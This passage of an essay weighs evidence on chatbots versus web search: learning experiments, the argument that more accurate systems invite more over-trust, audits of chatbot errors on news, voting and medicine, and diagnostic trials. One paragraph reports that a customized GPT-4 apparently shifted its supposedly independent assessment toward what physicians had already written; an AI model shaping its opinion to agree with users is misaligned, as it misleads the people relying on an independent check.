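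Chatbots may also help people who struggle with ordinary search. Shah and Bender cite a 2016 experiment in which 89 adults looked for health information. Among those with low health literacy, 33 percent found a clinical trial that met certain criteria when they used a conversational agent, and none did when they used a regular search engine. That agent was built to guide people through their search, so the result doesn't carry over directly to today's chatbots. But it does show that having to work through a list of results can shut some people out.

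### Experiments on learning

If the claim about sense-making is right, people should learn less from a chatbot's summary than from web pages. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes one in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice.

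Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like what other ChatGPT users wrote. In a separate experiment, 1,501 people judged advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice from language model users less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

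Another of the experiments, with 1,979 people, comes close to testing Bender's always-correct chatbot. Everyone entered one query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary still led to shallower learning, so errors or missing facts cannot be the whole explanation. Adding live web links to summaries did not remove the difference. Yun told New Mexico State University's news service that a web search makes people compare and combine sources, while a language model does that work for them.

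The participants received the same payment regardless of how good their advice was, so the ChatGPT users may have stopped early because they had enough to finish the task. Short advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since people can know more than they write down.

A more recent experiment found no such difference, although the researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research one of four familiar controversies, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Before and after, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search users with 2.58, a difference well within chance (p = .55). Chatbot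 users' explanations scored 2.82 out of 4 and search users' scored 2.85.

The 2026 experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. People may also have had little left to learn about familiar controversies. Differences in time spent may explain part of the disagreement with Melumad and Yun, whose ChatGPT users spent less time learning than their search users. In the 2026 experiment, chatbot users spent longer, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. If how deeply people learn depends mostly on effort, chatbots harm learning when they lead people to stop early, and do much less harm when people keep asking questions. Neither study was designed to test this explanation.

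Results from smaller and broader studies are also mixed. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students used ChatGPT to learn about one subject and Google to learn about another. The subjects, how the internet works and how the power grid works, were assigned at random. The students' exchanges with ChatGPT seemed richer, but they did not learn more overall. *The calculator analogy*, an article on using language models well, reports that four large reviews from 2025 found the models were associated with moderate to large gains in achievement. Those reviews cover language models in education generally, so they don't show whether a chatbot teaches better than a web search. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) describe earlier findings from outside the laboratory that are consistent with people exploring more when they use language models.

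The evidence so far supports a limited version of the critics' claim: summaries can make learning shallower, at least when people are learning how to do something and have no reason to go further. Bender's larger worry is that people will gradually lose the ability to judge sources. Experiments that measure what someone knows about gardening or school uniforms after one session can't show whether this will happen.

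### What the critics would build instead

Shah and Bender expected companies to go ahead with chatbots anyway, so they proposed safeguards. Companies should tell users about a system's limits, the text behind it, the commercial interests that shape its results and the biases it may repeat. They should also give people a way to get harmful results corrected. For search in general, Shah and Bender want tools that support all sixteen strategies, show sources prominently and help people become better at judging them. Their 2024 paper does accept using a language model to rephrase a query so that it matches more documents, because the searcher can still read the documents.

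Shah has since explored further what AI could do for search. According to *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), an essay on search, he co-wrote a 2025 follow-up to an article predicting that AI agents would transform how people search. In March 2026 he presented AI as a scaffold that should support learning, not bypass it. He still describes information seeking as "a process through which understanding emerges", and in a 2025 paper with Lynda Tamine he rejected the idea that people "collaborate" with AI because it obscures who is responsible. When the essayist called AI "just a tool", Shah agreed about what AI is but thought the phrase might understate the practical stakes, since companies deploy these systems as if they had agency. He and Bender therefore disagree more about what to build than about why searching matters.

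*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes one way to use AI as a scaffold. Students ask a chatbot to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then use a search engine to check facts and revise their answer. Students still compare sources, which Bender values, provided they complete the search engine step.

Bender puts more weight on who runs the system. She agrees with critics who say that ordinary search engines are bad, but she blames this on leaving them to commercial interests, and chatbots don't change that. In *Information Access as a Public Good* (2024), she calls for more support for libraries, where staff help people find and make sense of information. She also argues that democratic access means helping to govern the system as well as being allowed to use it. Public ownership could remove the incentive to favor advertisers, but it wouldn't by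 itself ensure that people can make sense of what they find, because a public library could still run a chatbot that gives one answer without sources.

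## Does greater accuracy make over-trust more dangerous?

Bender, who objects even to a chatbot that is always right, wrote in November 2024 that a system that is right 95 percent of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right 50 percent of the time. She reasoned that people would trust the better system more and would probably be less able to check the 5 percent it got wrong. If so, making a chatbot more accurate could leave its users with more false beliefs.

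### The arithmetic

An error misleads someone only if the system makes it and the user fails to catch it:

accepted errors = error rate × share of errors not caught

The catch rates in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

| Accuracy | Errors per 100 answers | Share users catch | Errors users accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20% | 4 |

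If users catch 95 percent of the weaker system's errors, the stronger system misleads them more often than the weaker one does, as Bender feared, but if they catch 80 percent, it misleads them less often.

Raising accuracy from 50 to 95 percent cuts errors tenfold, so Bender's claim holds only if the share of errors that users miss rises more than tenfold. Between the first and last rows, that share rises sixteenfold, from 5 to 80 percent. But if users already miss a tenth of the weaker system's errors, the stronger one cannot mislead them on a larger share of questions, even if they miss every error.

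Bender's claim therefore requires people to catch more than nine in ten mistakes by a system that is wrong half the time. Readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than chance at spotting wrong answers, even though the models failed often. However, these readers could not look anything up and did not know how often the models failed. Someone who learned that a chatbot was wrong half the time might check everything or stop using it, and then the claim could be true. But a person who ignores every answer also loses the 50 correct ones.

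The sum also leaves out how much people use each system. If someone asks the stronger system in the table three times as many questions, they accept 12 errors, more than the 10 in the middle row, but also get 285 correct answers instead of 50. And the sum counts all errors equally, though a wrong date in a pub quiz does far less harm than a wrong drug dose.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that any single error is more likely to mislead when it comes from a system that is usually right. The size of this effect depends on the subject. Bender grants that programmers can catch many wrong answers by running the code, though she doubts they would notice security problems. A mathematician who can verify a proof with a proof checker doesn't need to trust the model.

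### Right "just by chance"

In the same post, Bender wrote that if someone uses a language model instead of search and gets a correct answer, "this is just by chance". This is hard to reconcile with her example of a system that is right 95 percent of the time, because a system that guessed would almost never be right on a question with many possible answers.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three models from 2024 on ten medical scenarios. Doctors had helped write the scenarios for the study, so the models could not have seen them in training. The models chose among five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They chose correctly in 49 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. They also named at least one relevant condition in 95 percent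 of cases, without a list to choose from.

Bender may instead mean by "chance" that true answers are a lucky by-product of training, which rewards a model for plausible continuations whether or not they are true. But if most of the text about a subject is accurate, plausible continuations will usually be true, and not by luck. Steyvers and colleagues also found that models' internal probabilities helped to predict which of their answers were correct, which would be impossible if correct answers occurred at random.

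The warning still holds for unfamiliar questions. A model that answers questions about common illnesses correctly may do much worse on a local election deadline that changed last month, and its answer will be just as fluent.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Audits of chatbots give very different error rates, partly because they count different things. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 percent, according to a statement from the German broadcaster DW. These issues included poor sourcing, missing context and confusing opinion with fact, so the figure does not mean that 45 percent of the answers were false. The assistants had also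 improved since an earlier BBC study, in which 51 percent of answers had significant issues. In the BBC's results from the new study, 37 percent did.

An audit of Google's AI Overviews comes closer to measuring accuracy alone. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times, based on SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times* reports that accuracy rose from 85 percent with Gemini 2 to 91 percent with Gemini 3, which means errors fell from 15 in 100 to 9. For users to accept more errors than before, the share of errors they miss would have to rise by more than two thirds, for example from 50 percent to 84. Bender's argument is therefore more plausible for a modest upgrade like this than for her own example, which needs a tenfold rise in that share.

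The same audit supports her worry that errors become harder to check. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 percent with Gemini 2 to 56 percent with Gemini 3. About 54 of every 100 answers were therefore both correct and fully supported before the upgrade, compared with about 40 afterward. After the upgrade, a user who opened the links would more often have found that they didn't settle whether the answer was correct.

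In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* also compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited sources failed to support one claim in nine. This is closer to Oumi's 56 percent than it looks, because one answer can contain many claims. If each claim had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, independently of the others, about 45 percent of five-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

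Chatbots differ widely in how accurately they answer questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on seven chatbots and AI search tools that researchers tested before the American midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude gave such answers about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In 5.9 percent of all answers, or somewhat under half of the faulty ones, the errors could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

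Chatbots did much better on patients' questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* tested five public chatbots in late May 2026 and gave 107 of 110 answers the top score for agreement with medical guidelines. The researchers warn that because so many answers got the top score, the scale could not distinguish good answers from excellent ones or show that patients could safely rely on them alone. They also found that the answers gave readers few visible ways to check them.

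False claims spreading online are harder for chatbots to handle. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had repeated such claims, in some cases after it had published corrections. Results on elections, medicine and rumors suggest that a chatbot's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

### Whether people check

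Many people who see an AI summary don't open its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

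These figures fit Bender's prediction that summaries discourage people from reading the sources, but they don't prove it. Google showed summaries more often for long queries and for questions, and people who ask a simple question may not need to open another page. Pew also reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some users may have seen a different results page in March. Low click rates show that people rarely checked the cited sources, but not that they believed the answer, because a person who doesn't click may have ignored the summary, doubted it or already known the answer.

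Even a single click to check a source can matter. For *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) entered a misspelled query about problems with abortion into Google's experimental AI search in November 2023. The answer claimed that having an abortion made an infection four times more likely, and it cited a Texas Tribune article. The article had reported nearly the opposite, that among women whose waters broke too early, those who waited were four times as likely to develop an infection as those who ended the pregnancy.

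An experiment can test belief more directly, because researchers can see what people do with a wrong answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose the SUV in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The first four pairs were routine, and both groups chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers picked the fifth pair because the model tended to report one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

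On that pair, 93 percent of the search engine users chose correctly, but only 47 percent of the 51 model users did. The other 27 had all received a wrong answer, and none of them asked the model again about the oddly small cargo space it gave for a large SUV. Afterward, the model's users rated its reliability about as highly as the other group rated the search engine's.

This is good evidence of over-trust, at least in a task where participants earned no bonus for being right. But it weakens the claim that accuracy makes matters worse. If people catch no errors, they accept every one the system makes, so every gain in accuracy helps them. Bender's claim holds only if people check a bad system carefully and then check less as it improves. The four correct answers may have led these participants to check less, but the experiment did not include a tool that was often wrong from the start. A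 proper test would give different groups tools of different accuracy and count how many errors each group accepted.

### The cost of ignoring good answers

Some writers think that dismissing capable models is a worse mistake than over-trusting them. In a 2026 issue, the newsletter Progressives for AI criticizes people on the American left who call AI "just autocomplete". It draws on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, reporting that 44 percent of Republican political consultants use AI every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. In this view, people who dismiss the technology leave its advantages to their opponents. But the percentages only measure how often consultants use AI, and frequent use could also be a mistake.

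General distrust of a system does more harm as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose people can't tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones and become more suspicious of all of them. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, they reject 19 correct answers for every error they avoid. This is worth doing only if accepting an error does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. With a system that is right half the time, they reject only one correct answer for every error they avoid.

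Doubting a language model is sometimes still worthwhile. A voter who doubts a chatbot's registration deadline can check an official website in a couple of minutes, while relying on a wrong deadline could keep them from voting. People lose much more by doubting a model when they have no other source of help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those who could use a language model named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85 percent of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The students without a model did not choose to go without it, so the trial measures what people can lose by not using one, whatever their reason.

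Cases of people losing accuracy because they distrusted good advice are harder to find. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues seemed to be one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions. The physicians might also have written poor prompts, and the trial did not test either explanation.

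Physicians did better in a later trial that changed how they used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 physicians paste each case into a customized GPT-4, which compared its own assessment with theirs and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, those who saw it second scored 82 percent, and those with only ordinary resources scored 75 percent. Among those who saw the AI's opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so when the opinion made a difference, ignoring it would usually have been a mistake. However, the model appeared to adjust its supposedly independent assessment to what the physician had already written.

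Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to handle medical scenarios with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. People without a model were better at naming a relevant condition than those with one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

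The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations, but only about half of those suggestions made it into people's answers. Under-trust is not the only possible explanation, because people had to choose among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, only 34 percent of which were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39 percent were correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, people began by giving only part of the relevant information. A chatbot that asks better questions might fix this, and the 2024 models in the trial are now old. For these users, though, a model's 95 percent accuracy in a test was a poor guide to the accuracy of the help they got.

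Advice from human experts raises similar problems, and Bender expects the objection that humans make mistakes too. She answers that people are accountable for what they say, and that others know each person has particular experience and expertise. This is a good reason to prefer a doctor to a chatbot when a doctor is available, but a weaker reason to prefer an anonymous web page or no advice at all.

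### Calibrated trust or refusal

Blanket trust and blanket suspicion both fail because people can't tell which answers are wrong. Many researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on each answer about as much as its reliability warrants. Spatharioti and colleagues tried to achieve this in a second experiment, in which 120 people used an AI search tool. For some of them, the tool highlighted a number in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50 percent or less.

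On the pair of SUVs where the model often erred, 26 percent of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53 percent when low confidence was highlighted in red and 58 percent when high confidence was also highlighted in green. The colors also led people to check the model more where it was likely to be wrong. Among those who saw highlighting and began with a complete question, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on an earlier routine pair, compared with 15 of 31 on the difficult one. The researchers had arranged the task so that the model's errors usually came with low confidence, so highlighting would help people less with a tool that was confidently wrong.

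In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Decca Muldowney, a journalist and writer-in-residence at Gebru's institute, reject the search for a responsible way to use these systems as an "untenable middle ground" (Bender and Muldowney, 2026). Bender (2026) announced the essay in August as a guide to moving "towards firm 'AI' resistance". Bender and Muldowney do allow for some older tools, such as software that turns scanned pages into text, which they think companies misleadingly group with chatbots under the name "AI".

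Some users say they verify every output and aren't losing their skills. In one of their six points, Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know they are safe. The question is fair because omissions are hard to notice and checking every answer can take as long as an ordinary search. But users can partly answer it by keeping records. If someone carefully checks 60 randomly chosen answers of the same kind and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, because a higher rate would produce 60 answers without an error less than 5 percent of the time. Users would have to repeat the check for each new subject or model, and it works only for errors they can recognize.

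A better record of accuracy would not satisfy Bender and Muldowney, because most of their case is not about reliability. They object to the companies behind the systems and to the harm that data centers do, and they ask people to consider what need a chatbot meets and how else they could meet it. An accurate chatbot can still be harmful in these ways, so someone might reasonably refuse to use it while admitting that its answers are good. Another critic of the industry, the blogger charitydotwtf, lists similar harms in *Make AI Boring Again*, including unpaid use of people's work, exploited data workers and heavy use of energy and water, but argues that people should learn to use AI so that they can criticize it better and set limits on it.
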